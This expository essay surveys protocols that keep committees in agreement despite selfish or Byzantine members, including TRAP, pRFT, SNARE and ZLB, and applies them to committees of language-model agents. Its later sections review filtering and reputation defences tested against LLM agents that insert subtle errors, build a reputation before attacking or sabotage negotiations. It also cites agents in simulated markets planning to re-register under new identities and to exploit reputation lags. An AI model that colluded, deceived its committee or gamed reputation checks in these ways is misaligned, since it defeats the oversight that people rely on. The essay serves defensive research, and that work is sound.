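A Byzantine guarantee must hold even if the corrupted members do the worst they can, which is why it tolerates so few of them. A designer who knows what those members want can sometimes make an attack lead to a result they dislike, or pay one of them to expose the others. Several protocols use this knowledge to keep a committee in agreement even when half or more of its members are corrupted.

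### Punishing an attacker with the answer it likes least

*Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary* (Groce, Katz and colleagues, 2012) considers a single attacker who controls t of a committee's n members, while the rest are honest. Every member starts with a 0 or a 1, and all honest members must end with the same value. If the honest members all start with the same value, they must end with it. The attacker cares only about whether the honest members agree on 0, agree on 1 or disagree.

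If an attacker can make corrupted members do anything, no protocol can guarantee both that the honest members end with the same value and that they keep any value they all started with, once half the members are corrupted. Suppose that five of ten members start with 0 and the other five with 1. If those that started with 0 are corrupted but act like honest members, the other five must end with 1, because every honest member started with 1. If those that started with 1 are corrupted instead and act honestly, the other five must end with 0. No honest member can tell either case from one in which all ten are honest, so when all ten are honest, half the committee ends with 0 and half with 1.

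This limit disappears if the designer knows, for example, that agreement on 0 is the outcome the attacker likes least. Every member then announces its value to the whole committee. If all the announcements match, the committee adopts that value, and otherwise it adopts 0. When the honest members all hold 1, the attacker can change the result only by announcing a 0, which produces the outcome it likes least. When they all hold 0, the result is 0 whatever the attacker does. The protocol works even if only one member is honest.

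The number of corrupted members a committee can tolerate therefore depends on what the designer knows:

| What the designer knows about the attacker | Corrupted members tolerated |
|---|---|
| Nothing (and members cannot sign messages) | Fewer than a third |
| Its full order of preference | Any number below n |
| Only that it likes disagreement best | Fewer than a third |
| Only that it likes disagreement least | Fewer than half |

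Knowing that the attacker wants disagreement doesn't help by itself, because the designer also has to know which answer would punish it. If a prediction-market panel has one member whose owner holds YES contracts and another whose owner holds NO contracts, no single answer punishes both.

The protocol also adopts a default answer unless the members are unanimous, which suits members that can all observe the same fact but not members that make mistakes. If nine honest members are each right 80 percent of the time and the correct answer is 1, all nine announce 1 only 13 percent of the time. The other 87 percent of the time, the committee adopts the wrong answer even without an attacker. This is still a success under Groce and colleagues' definition, because honest members that start with different values may agree on either one.

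Knowing what an attacker wants can also save time. *Rational Broadcast Protocols against Timid Adversaries* (Yamashita and Yasunaga, 2023) assumes an attacker that wants to cause disagreement but would rather not be detected. Against this attacker, the paper's protocol delivers one sender's value to everyone in five rounds of messages, however many members are corrupted. If the attacker doesn't mind being detected and corrupts up to 33 members, the protocol may need 38 rounds, and any protocol without randomness needs at least 34 in the worst case.

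### How a split pays

The attacker in Groce and colleagues' model controls every member it corrupts, so none of them can betray it. In *TRAP*, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2022) study plots among k selfish and t Byzantine members of a blockchain committee whose messages may take an unknown time to arrive. Each selfish member decides for itself whether to stay loyal to the plot.

A committee of 100 can require 67 signatures for a decision, so that 33 silent members cannot block one. But if 34 members collude, they can send 33 of the honest members one signed version of the decision and the other 33 a conflicting one. Each group then counts 67 signatures, including its own, and treats its version as final until it hears from the other group. In the meantime, the colluding members can spend the same money twice, once in each version.

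*Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021) shows that, with such delays, protocols designed only to handle crashes cannot tolerate a single selfish member, even if they can tolerate almost half the members crashing.

Two conflicting signatures from one member prove that it cheated and can justify slashing its deposit, but the proof may arrive only after the plotters have spent the money and withdrawn their deposits. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) describes an attack in which selfish members coordinate to profit from a double spend without being punished.

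### Paying a plotter to talk

TRAP inserts an extra stage before a decision becomes final and offers a reward for exposing a plot during that stage:

1. Every member puts down a deposit L.
2. The committee votes with signed messages, but the result is only provisional. If two groups reach different results, at least 34 members must have signed both.
3. Each member sends out an encrypted message, which normally contains a fingerprint of its provisional result. A plotter that decides to betray the others holds its message back until it has collected their conflicting signatures, then encrypts those instead.
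4. Members list the encrypted messages they have received, and only then release the keys.
5. If 67 fingerprints match, the result becomes final. If a message contains proof of fraud, the committee picks one of the betrayers at random and pays it a reward R. All the other proven cheats lose their deposits, including betrayers that lost the draw. The committee then settles on one of the two versions by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order.

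The encryption stops plotters from copying a betrayal once they see it. Without encryption, the Byzantine members could threaten to claim the reward themselves whenever a selfish member tried to, and that threat might keep everyone loyal to the plot.

Let t₀ be the largest number of Byzantine members that the ordinary protocol can handle, which is 33 here. To stop the split, the number of betrayers m must exceed

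(k + t − n)/2 + t₀.

With 39 selfish and 10 Byzantine plotters, this comes to 7.5, so eight must betray. If only seven do, the remaining 42 plotters can still bring groups of 25 and 26 honest members up to 67 signatures each.

The reward comes from the cheats' own deposits. At least 34 members are proven to have cheated and one of them wins, so 33 deposits are available and R can be 33L. Suppose the split would bring in G = 10,000 points and the Byzantine plotters leave all of it to the selfish ones. Each selfish plotter's share is then 256 points. With a deposit of 80 the reward is 2,640, and each of eight betrayers can expect

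2,640/8 − (7/8) × 80 = 260 points,

slightly more than its share of the loot. The honest members pay nothing. A group made up only of selfish members cannot profit by staging a plot to collect the reward either, because it would lose at least as much in deposits.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove their result for committees in which

n > max(3k/2 + 3t, 2(k + t)).

With n = 100 and t = 10, this allows k = 39, so the committee can tolerate 49 corrupted members instead of 33. The paper also proves that when message delays are unknown, no protocol can guarantee agreement beyond the usual one-third limit unless it gives enough plotters a reason to betray the others.

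The designer needs a good estimate of G. If the split is really worth 12,000 points, each share is 308 and betrayal is no longer profitable. A bet placed outside the system could easily make that much difference. The designer doesn't know the mix of plotters either, so Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli set each deposit slightly above G/t₀. Each member then deposits about 3 percent of the possible gain, and the whole committee's deposits total roughly three times the gain.

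### Will anyone betray if the others stay loyal?

A betrayer gets the 260 points only if seven other plotters betray too. Srivastava and Gujar (2024) point out in *Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority* that a betrayer gets nothing if the split succeeds anyway. The table gives one selfish plotter's expected payoff in the example.

| Other plotters that betray | It stays loyal | It betrays |
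|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 256 | 0 |
| 7 | 256 | 260 |
| 8 | −80 | 222 |
| All 38 | −80 | −10 |

When k + t is greater than t₀ + 2, which means 36 or more plotters in a committee of 100, a lone betrayer cannot stop the split and so never collects the reward. Staying loyal is then the best response if nobody else betrays, so a plot in which everyone stays loyal is an equilibrium, however large the reward. With 34 or 35 plotters, one betrayal is enough to stop the split, and the reward works as intended.

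A plotter that expects all the others to betray would lose 10 points on average by joining them, so it does better by staying out of the plot. The selfish members are therefore likely to end up with either no plot or a successful one. Srivastava and Gujar argue that they will favour the successful plot because all of them gain more from it, especially if the committee decides repeatedly and the plotters agree to stop cooperating for good after any betrayal.

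TRAP's proof shows only that betrayal is better when m − 1 others also betray, so the criticism is correct about the payoffs. The criticism also undermines the claim that TRAP is (k,t)-robust. Read literally, that condition rules out any joint deviation from which all the selfish members gain, and a split in which everyone stays loyal is such a deviation. TRAP can still make a plot risky for members that don't trust each other. Each of the 39 has to believe that fewer than eight of the others will betray, and a larger deposit increases the loss from a mistake. This would be a weak deterrent against copies of one language model. Copies that expect to make the same choice only have to compare 256 points for loyalty with −10 for betrayal.

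### Members that want a delay

TRAP also assumes that selfish members gain only from a split. Srivastava and Gujar define four types of selfish member by what it gains or loses in each situation, where α is a positive number:

| Type | No decisions | Censorship | Split | Normal operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | α | α | α | 0 |
| 2 | −α | α | α | 0 |
| 1 | −α | −α | α | 0 |
| 0 | −α | −α | −α | 0 |

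Censorship here means that the committee keeps making decisions but leaves out certain transactions.

They argue that no protocol can guarantee agreement against type 3 if the selfish and Byzantine members together make up between a third and a half of the committee. These members can simply stay silent. With 49 of them in a committee of 100, the 51 honest members can never collect 67 signatures. Since messages may be delayed for an unknown time, nobody can prove that a silent member isn't just slow, so the protocol cannot punish it. (The argument works when the honest members are too few to reach the threshold alone, as they are here.)

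Type 2 members can stay silent more selectively, stopping the round whenever an honest member is proposing and taking part when one of their own proposes a block without the transactions they want to censor. The committee still makes progress, but those transactions never get through.

Most committees of language models can deal with delay more easily, because the program that runs them can set a deadline and fine any member that misses it. A member that wants the committee to reach no decision would then have to delay in a less obvious way, such as by raising one more objection in a debate.

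For type 1, Srivastava and Gujar propose a protocol called pRFT, in which the honest members find proof of cheating themselves, so no conspirator has to betray the others. A leader proposes a block, and the members vote and then confirm the result in signed messages. Before the decision becomes final, they exchange the signatures they collected and look for members that signed two conflicting values. If they find too many, they publish the proof, the cheating members lose their deposits, and the block does not become final.

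The protocol allows t < n/4 and k + t < n/2, so a committee of 100 can have at most 24 Byzantine members and 49 corrupted members in total. The protocol tolerates this many mainly because it raises the threshold from 67 to 76 signatures. To split the committee, 49 corrupted members would need two separate groups of at least 27 honest members, but there are only 51 honest members, so a split is impossible whatever the corrupted members want. Their motives matter only because the committee cannot reach 76 signatures without some of theirs. Type 1 members are willing to sign because they lose if the committee makes no decision.

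### When the threshold does the work

*WIP: SNARE* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh, 2026) takes this idea further with a successor to TRAP. It considers committees of n = 5f + 1 members, at most f of them Byzantine, in which a decision needs 4f + 1 signatures. With f = 20, that is 81 signatures out of 101. After reaching a provisional result, all members broadcast it once more, and it becomes final only if 81 of them report the same result.

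Splitting this last round takes at least 2 × 81 − 101 = 61 plotters. With 60 or fewer, the committee can prevent a split without deposits, rewards or a theory of what the plotters want. But it still needs enough of them to take part. If more than 20 members stay silent, the committee can't decide anything, whereas an ordinary committee of about the same size can cope with 33 silent members.

Above 60 plotters, SNARE pays plotters to betray the others. Any two sets of 81 signatures share at least 61 signers, so a split exposes at least 61 cheats. Their deposits can fund a large reward even if each deposit is small. For a block worth $10 million and 65 plotters, 20 of them Byzantine, a deposit of about $11,500 per member is enough. The required deposit per member stays below 0.5 percent of the possible gain up to 74 plotters, or about 73 percent of the committee. Beyond that, too many cheats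 remain among the members that must choose the winner of the reward.

The same analysis raises TRAP's limit from one half of the committee to five ninths. For n = 100 and t = 10, the largest tolerable k rises from 39 to 45.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh do not cite Srivastava and Gujar, but they state in their proof that betrayal is the best response "once m−1 others bait". The loyal equilibrium therefore survives whenever it takes two or more betrayers to stop the split, which in this committee means 63 or more plotters. SNARE's most secure result covers up to 60 plotters and does not depend on anyone's motives.

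### Members that no reward can turn

ZLB is a blockchain designed for members that always want disagreement. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2023), in *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities*, call these members *deceitful*. A selfish member in TRAP joins a split only if it gains more than it would from the alternatives. A deceitful member keeps sending conflicting messages even when they have no chance of success, so offering it a reward would not change its behavior.

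Its persistence makes it easy to catch, because every pair of conflicting messages is proof of fraud. The voting protocol inside ZLB excludes the sender and carries on without it. With d deceitful members and q *benign* ones, which may crash or fall silent but never send conflicting messages, it works if

n > 3t + d + 2q.

In a committee of 100 members, with 10 Byzantine and none benign, this allows 69 deceitful members if a decision needs 90 signatures. A deceitful member reduces the committee's tolerance much less than a Byzantine one because it follows the protocol except when it sends conflicting messages. The designer here relies on knowing what the members will do and doesn't have to estimate what a split is worth to them.

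At the usual threshold of two thirds, ZLB can still split temporarily once the deceitful and Byzantine members reach a third of the committee. If they stay below two thirds, ZLB excludes the proven cheats, merges the conflicting versions and uses the cheats' deposits to cover the losses. Repairing a split afterwards is acceptable for refundable payments, but not for a decision that people have already acted on.

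All these protocols need some honest members. According to *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (2026), *CoBRA* (2025) proved that when message delays are unknown, no protocol is secure if every member is either selfish or Byzantine. The newer paper avoids this limit by assuming that messages arrive within a known time, and that the people who use the decisions pass on every signed result they receive and wait before acting on it. They can then discover two conflicting results before anyone relies on either.

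### What carries over to committees of AI agents?

A panel like Kota's, where a trusted program counts the votes, cannot end up with conflicting rulings, so it gains nothing from TRAP or its successors. These protocols are more relevant to systems such as GenLayer, whose validators must agree on each outcome among themselves. Even there, they ensure only that all validators record the same ruling. If most members vote YES against the evidence, the protocol will make YES final.

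They also depend on misconduct that anyone can prove. An honest member never signs two conflicting values, so two such signatures prove misconduct. But a member that favours its owner's contracts signs one vote and shows it to everybody, so the vote looks like an honest mistake. Suppose one member in ten has a stake in the wrong answer and always votes for it, while the others are wrong 20 percent of the time. Only 36 percent of the wrong votes then come from selfish members. A designer who confiscated a deposit for every wrong vote would punish honest members nearly two times out of three, and would first have to find out which votes were wrong.

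Some misconduct in AI committees does leave proof. If agents sign their messages in a debate, two colleagues can compare messages and catch a member that told one it was certain and the other that it had doubts. A signed offer to trade votes, or a bribe paid through an automatic contract, could also serve as evidence, and a designer could reward a member for handing it over. As in TRAP, the reward should come from the plotters' deposits so that members don't invent plots to collect it. Such rewards wouldn't help against members whose interests merely coincide, since they have no agreement to reveal.

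It is also unclear whether language models would respond to such a reward. The proofs behind TRAP, pRFT and SNARE assume that members calculate their payoffs correctly. The models in Cahyono's experiment that kept colluding after the reward had stopped might be just as slow to notice that betrayal had become profitable.

A committee can raise its voting threshold without knowing what its corrupted members want, but this blocks many more decisions in a committee that makes judgements than in a blockchain committee. The honest members of a blockchain committee can all check the same block and sign it, so it is reasonable to require 81 matching signatures out of 101. Honest language models often disagree. Suppose the nine-voter committee requires seven matching votes instead of five, and two selfish members vote for the wrong answer. The chance of a wrong decision falls from 14.8 percent to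 0.5 percent, but the committee now reaches the right answer only if all seven honest members vote for it, which happens 21 percent of the time. In the remaining 79 percent of cases the committee decides nothing, which is what a member that profits from delay would want.

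## Do filtering and reputation stop a selfish member?

Raising the voting threshold blocks good decisions along with bad ones. A committee can instead keep its threshold and give less influence to members whose answers look wrong. *Filtering* does this based on each answer as it arrives, while *reputation* uses the member's record. Neither method requires retraining the honest members, which Blumenkamp and Prorok had to do.

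Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, complained that researchers often tested reputation systems for online markets on simple agents that cheat at random rather than on motivated attackers. Tests of defences for language models have a similar gap. None of the experiments on the three main defences below included a member that maximises its own payoff, so any conclusion about how these defences would handle a selfish member is an inference.

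### Dropping the worst answers

*Self-Anchored Consensus*, the method proposed in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, has no central vote-counter. Agents exchange answers with their neighbours in a network, and each does its own filtering:

1. Each agent answers the question and rates its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends its answer to its neighbours and rates the answers it receives, ignoring how confident the senders claim to be.
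3. It looks at the answers it rated below its own and drops the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It revises its answer using the ones it kept, then rates the result.

The agents repeat the last three steps for a fixed number of rounds, six in the tests. The main test used F = 3 and seven agents: four stronger models, two weaker ones and one adversary. The comparison method trusts each agent's stated confidence, and the adversary always claimed to be certain. On 100 maths problems, with every agent connected to every other, the stronger models' accuracy fell from 81 to 50 percent under the comparison method but only to 78 percent under Self-Anchored Consensus. In a harder test with four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversaries, accuracy fell from 100 to 10 percent under the comparison method and to 93 percent under Self-Anchored Consensus. The filter prevented most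 of the loss in accuracy, but these agents would have done better by ignoring one another.

The adversary in these tests repeated a weak model's answers and claimed to be certain. Self-Anchored Consensus ignores that claim, so the adversary was little more than another weak agent. A selfish member would instead look for the most convincing case for the answer it wants. If at most F of an agent's neighbours are Byzantine and the network is well enough connected, every answer the agent keeps has a rating at least as high as the lowest rating it gives a reliable agent's answer. But a wrong answer can still get a high rating. An agent can check a maths proof for errors, but it may find a biased argument for a grant candidate just as convincing as an honest one.

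*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) assigns rating to a separate group of evaluators and combines their scores with the geometric median. The simulated corrupted workers inserted advertisements into their answers and changed numbers at random. A worker's owner might profit from the advertisements but would be unlikely to profit from the random changes, so this did not test a selfish member either.

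### Weighting members by past contribution

Self-Anchored Consensus keeps no record of past behaviour. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give each agent a credibility score, which starts at, say, 0.5. The agents answer a question, usually after some discussion, and a coordinator combines their answers, giving more weight to the more credible agents. A judge then gives the team a reward r between −1 and 1 for the final answer and estimates each agent's contribution to it. Each agent's credibility becomes

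new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × r),

where η sets how fast the scores change. An agent that contributes heavily to a bad answer therefore loses the most.

In the main tests, two of the five agents were honest and three had instructions to insert subtle errors. All five ran on the same small model. Adding credibility scores to the coordinator improved its results in nearly every setting. With Qwen2.5 on school maths problems, for example, accuracy rose from 65 to 75.5 percent. Plain majority voting did even better on these problems, although most of the agents were adversaries. Some adversaries switched to the right answer during the discussion, which a member with a stake in the wrong answer would have less reason to do.

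The method also depends heavily on its judge. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the much smaller Llama 3.2 as the judge cut Qwen's accuracy by 54 percent. A poor judge would especially help a selfish member, because a false answer that convinces the judge earns a positive reward and raises the member's credibility.

Even if the judge notices the error, the penalty may be small. Ebrahimi and colleagues' examples imply an η of about 0.1. At that rate, being responsible for 40 percent of a completely wrong answer lowers an agent's credibility from 0.50 to 0.48. Contributing 20 percent to each of two fully correct answers would restore almost all of the loss. The examples also seem to subtract the team's average contribution first, which would halve the penalty. Slow updates are reasonable for estimating how good an agent usually is, but they do little to deter a rare, deliberate lie.

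### Checking members with good records

A member can also build a good record in order to exploit it. Suppose ten agents have to find the centre of a circle, and the seven honest ones give the right answer. If the other three have built up more total weight than those seven, their wrong answer wins. In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this example to argue that a committee should check a member's current answer as well as its past record.

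MiniRep gives each answer a quality score, based on how well it agrees with the other answers and on a small language model's estimate of whether it is correct. A second model checks for signs of manipulation. MiniRep then multiplies each member's historical weight by a factor that rises with the current answer's quality score and falls sharply as signs of manipulation increase. It also limits the influence of copies, so three equally weighted agents running on one model count for at most 1.11 times as much as one of them.

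After the decision, MiniRep updates two records of quality. With n earlier answers and a current quality score q, the long-term record becomes

((12 + n) × old record + q) / (13 + n).

The recent record moves 30 percent of the way towards q if q is lower than the record, and 8 percent of the way otherwise. Both records start at 0.30. After 30 answers of quality 0.9, the long-term record is 0.73 and the recent one is 0.85. One answer of quality 0.1 then lowers the long-term record only to 0.71, but the recent one to 0.63. It takes 21 more good answers for the recent record to recover. If MiniRep flags an answer as suspicious, it also restricts the member's influence for the next three tasks.

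Zhang and colleagues tested members that build a reputation before exploiting it. Three of the ten agents behaved honestly for 30 tasks and could attack during the remaining 70. In one version, all three attacked on every remaining task. In the other, only a chosen subset of the three attacked at a time. The paper reports programming results for the first version, with four choices of corrupted agents. MiniRep solved 81 to 82 percent of the tasks, the best alternative in each case solved 78 to 81 percent, and plain majority voting solved 45 to 48 percent. MiniRep's lead over the best alternative was only one to three tasks out of 100, which could easily be chance.

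MiniRep's final program never matched an attacker's program in either version. That includes the first attack after 30 honest tasks, which is the closest these experiments come to a selfish member's betrayal. MiniRep may protect less well on other kinds of task. Across the study's seven types of attack, an attacker's answer that got into the group MiniRep was choosing from became the final answer 26 percent of the time in maths and 18 percent in labelling emotions.

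Still, these attackers were scripted to start sabotaging at a fixed time, and they gained nothing from any particular wrong answer. A selfish member would instead wait for a decision that was worth more to it than its reputation.

### When is a reputation worth sacrificing?

Suppose a good reputation brings a member 1 point per round, starting next round, and the member discounts each further round by a factor of 0.9. Its reputation is then worth

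0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.

If one betrayal would certainly destroy this reputation for good, it pays only when it brings in more than 9 points beyond what the member would earn honestly that round. With less certain or shorter punishments, smaller gains are enough:

| What happens to the reputation | Betrayal pays above |
|---|---|
| Lost for good | 9 |
| Lost for good, but only if someone detects the betrayal, a 50 percent chance | 4.5 |
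| Lost for five rounds, then fully restored | 3.7 |
| Lost for three rounds, then fully restored | 2.4 |
| Lost for good, with only one round left | 0.9 |
| No rounds left, or no record kept | 0 |

Reputation therefore protects routine decisions best. It does not protect rare decisions with unusually high stakes, decisions whose right answer never becomes known, or decisions made shortly before a member leaves. For example, if a member of a prediction-market panel earns its owner $1 per question by keeping a good record, that record will not protect a market in which a false vote earns the owner $10. Self-Anchored Consensus is in the last row of the table because it doesn't punish a member in later decisions, so it has to catch every lie when it happens.

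The gain from a false vote also depends on how often that vote changes the result. In the nine-voter committee, a lone false vote raises the chance of a wrong decision by 3.7 percentage points, so the wrong decision must be worth about 245 points to the member before it would give up a reputation worth 9 points. If the member's good record has earned it three votes while everyone else has one, its false votes raise that chance by about 16 percentage points, and a wrong decision worth 56 points is enough. Weighting votes by reputation can therefore give the most trusted members more reason to vote falsely.

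*Tempting the Agent* (2026) models a similar choice for an AI agent that sells services. The agent can serve its customers honestly, or take whatever they currently entrust to it and start again with a damaged reputation. In both cases, a designer can reduce the temptation by limiting how much depends on one agent at a time, for example by capping voting weights in a committee.

Delays in spreading bad news also help a member that plans to leave. Sirur and Muller (2022), in *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, conclude that exploiting such delays is an effective exit strategy. A committee could hold back part of a member's pay until others have had time to check that member's last decisions.

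Language models seem to notice some of these opportunities. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested agents in a simulated market where reputation was the only safeguard, without telling them to exploit it. The agents showed intent to return under a new identity in 63.4 percent of cases, to exploit differences in the value of transactions in 23.2 percent, and to exploit delays in reputation updates in 16.2 percent. These figures measure intentions in a market, so they may not predict votes on a committee, but they suggest that a committee should not let a member escape a bad record by registering again. MiniRep assumes that each agent keeps one identity.

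### Detecting an adversary without reaching agreement

A bad reputation deters a member only if the others act on it. In another simulated market, described in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), repeated dealings did little to restrain dishonest experts because the language models playing their customers did not punish them.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studied this gap between knowing and acting. Five agents negotiated over projects in 20 successive games of up to 15 rounds each. A deal needed four of the five votes. One agent's secret goal was to make every negotiation fail. The other four aimed to reach a deal, though one or two of them bargained hard for better terms. Every game had at least one possible deal that met the minimum requirements of all four honest agents.

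After each game, the agents updated a trust score for each of the others, and they carried only these scores into the next game. They used one of three methods: counting good and bad behaviour, following a fixed set of measures, or choosing their own criteria. With two hard bargainers, the agents ranked the adversary least trustworthy in 82.5 to 100 percent of assessments by the fifth game.

This knowledge alone did not significantly increase agreement. The table shows the share of games that ended in a deal, with ranges covering the three scoring methods.

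| | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores and advice on using them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0–53.0% | 45.0–50.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 41.0–46.5% | 50.5–53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 43.0–48.5% | 42.5–52.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 35.5–45.0% | 58.0–68.5% |

Advice helped Grok much more than Gemini. To test whether it helped only by improving the trust scores, Sarker and colleagues gave Grok agents the advice along with scores from the runs without advice. With one hard bargainer, the agreement rate still rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on the scoring method. With the same advice, agents reached agreement in 55.5 percent of games when given random scores and 68.5 percent when given the best real scores. Grok's original scores had already shown whom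 to distrust, but its agents had used them poorly.

The most common mistake was overlooking that a deal needs all four honest votes if the adversary always votes no. Hard bargainers often rejected an acceptable offer to hold out for a better one, and their vote and the adversary's together blocked the deal. With two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90 percent of Gemini's failed games with trust scores. The agent that held out usually knew who the adversary was, but it recognised in only 0.8 percent of cases that its own vote was decisive.

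Even agents that understood this could only discount the adversary's arguments and plan around its vote, because the experiment gave them no way to exclude it. Suppose each honest agent accepts an acceptable offer from another honest agent half the time, which is close to the observed rate. All three other honest agents then accept it 12.5 percent of the time. If the committee excluded the adversary and required three of the remaining four votes, the offer would pass 50 percent of the time.

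This adversary had only one goal and never gained from a deal, so a good reputation was useful to it only as a disguise. A selfish member with a stake in one game out of 20 could behave well in the other 19, so the same scores would probably identify it less often. The others would also find it harder to act on a correct identification, because they would still want its vote and advice where it had no stake. The best response would be to exclude it from particular decisions rather than from the whole committee.

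### Excluding honest dissenters

The same defences can discard an honest member's answer when it disagrees with the rest. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* acknowledges that in Self-Anchored Consensus, an overconfident agent may give a correct answer a low rating and discard it. With F = 3 and a single adversary, an agent can drop at least two honest answers every round.

MiniRep also penalises disagreement. An answer that disagrees with the others gets a lower quality score, and the disagreement counts towards a flag, while an answer that agrees with the others is largely exempt. In the maths tests, across the five types of attack used to train its detection models, MiniRep flagged 34.8 percent of attackers' answers and 9.4 percent of all others. At those rates, if three of ten agents were attacking, nearly four in ten flags would fall on agents that were not. If only one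 of the ten were selfish, it attacked on one task in ten, and the detection rates stayed the same, about 96 percent of flags would fall on agents that were not attacking at the time. Some of those agents' flagged answers would be honest mistakes that deserve less weight, but the three-task restriction would still be unjustified.

Gemini had a similar problem in the negotiations. When it used the fixed set of measures, only 27 to 30 percent of its votes on proposals from agents it distrusted were on the adversary's proposals. Most of the rest were on proposals from honest agents that bargained hard. Some of the measures penalized an agent for rejecting proposals, but an agent may do so on principle as well as to cause trouble.

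Wrongful exclusion also changes what a selfish member should do when it has no stake in the answer. If disagreeing lowers its reputation, it does best to give the answer it expects from the others, just as it would if the committee paid members to agree. Basing reputation on whether a member's answers later prove correct avoids this problem, but only for questions whose answers can be checked.
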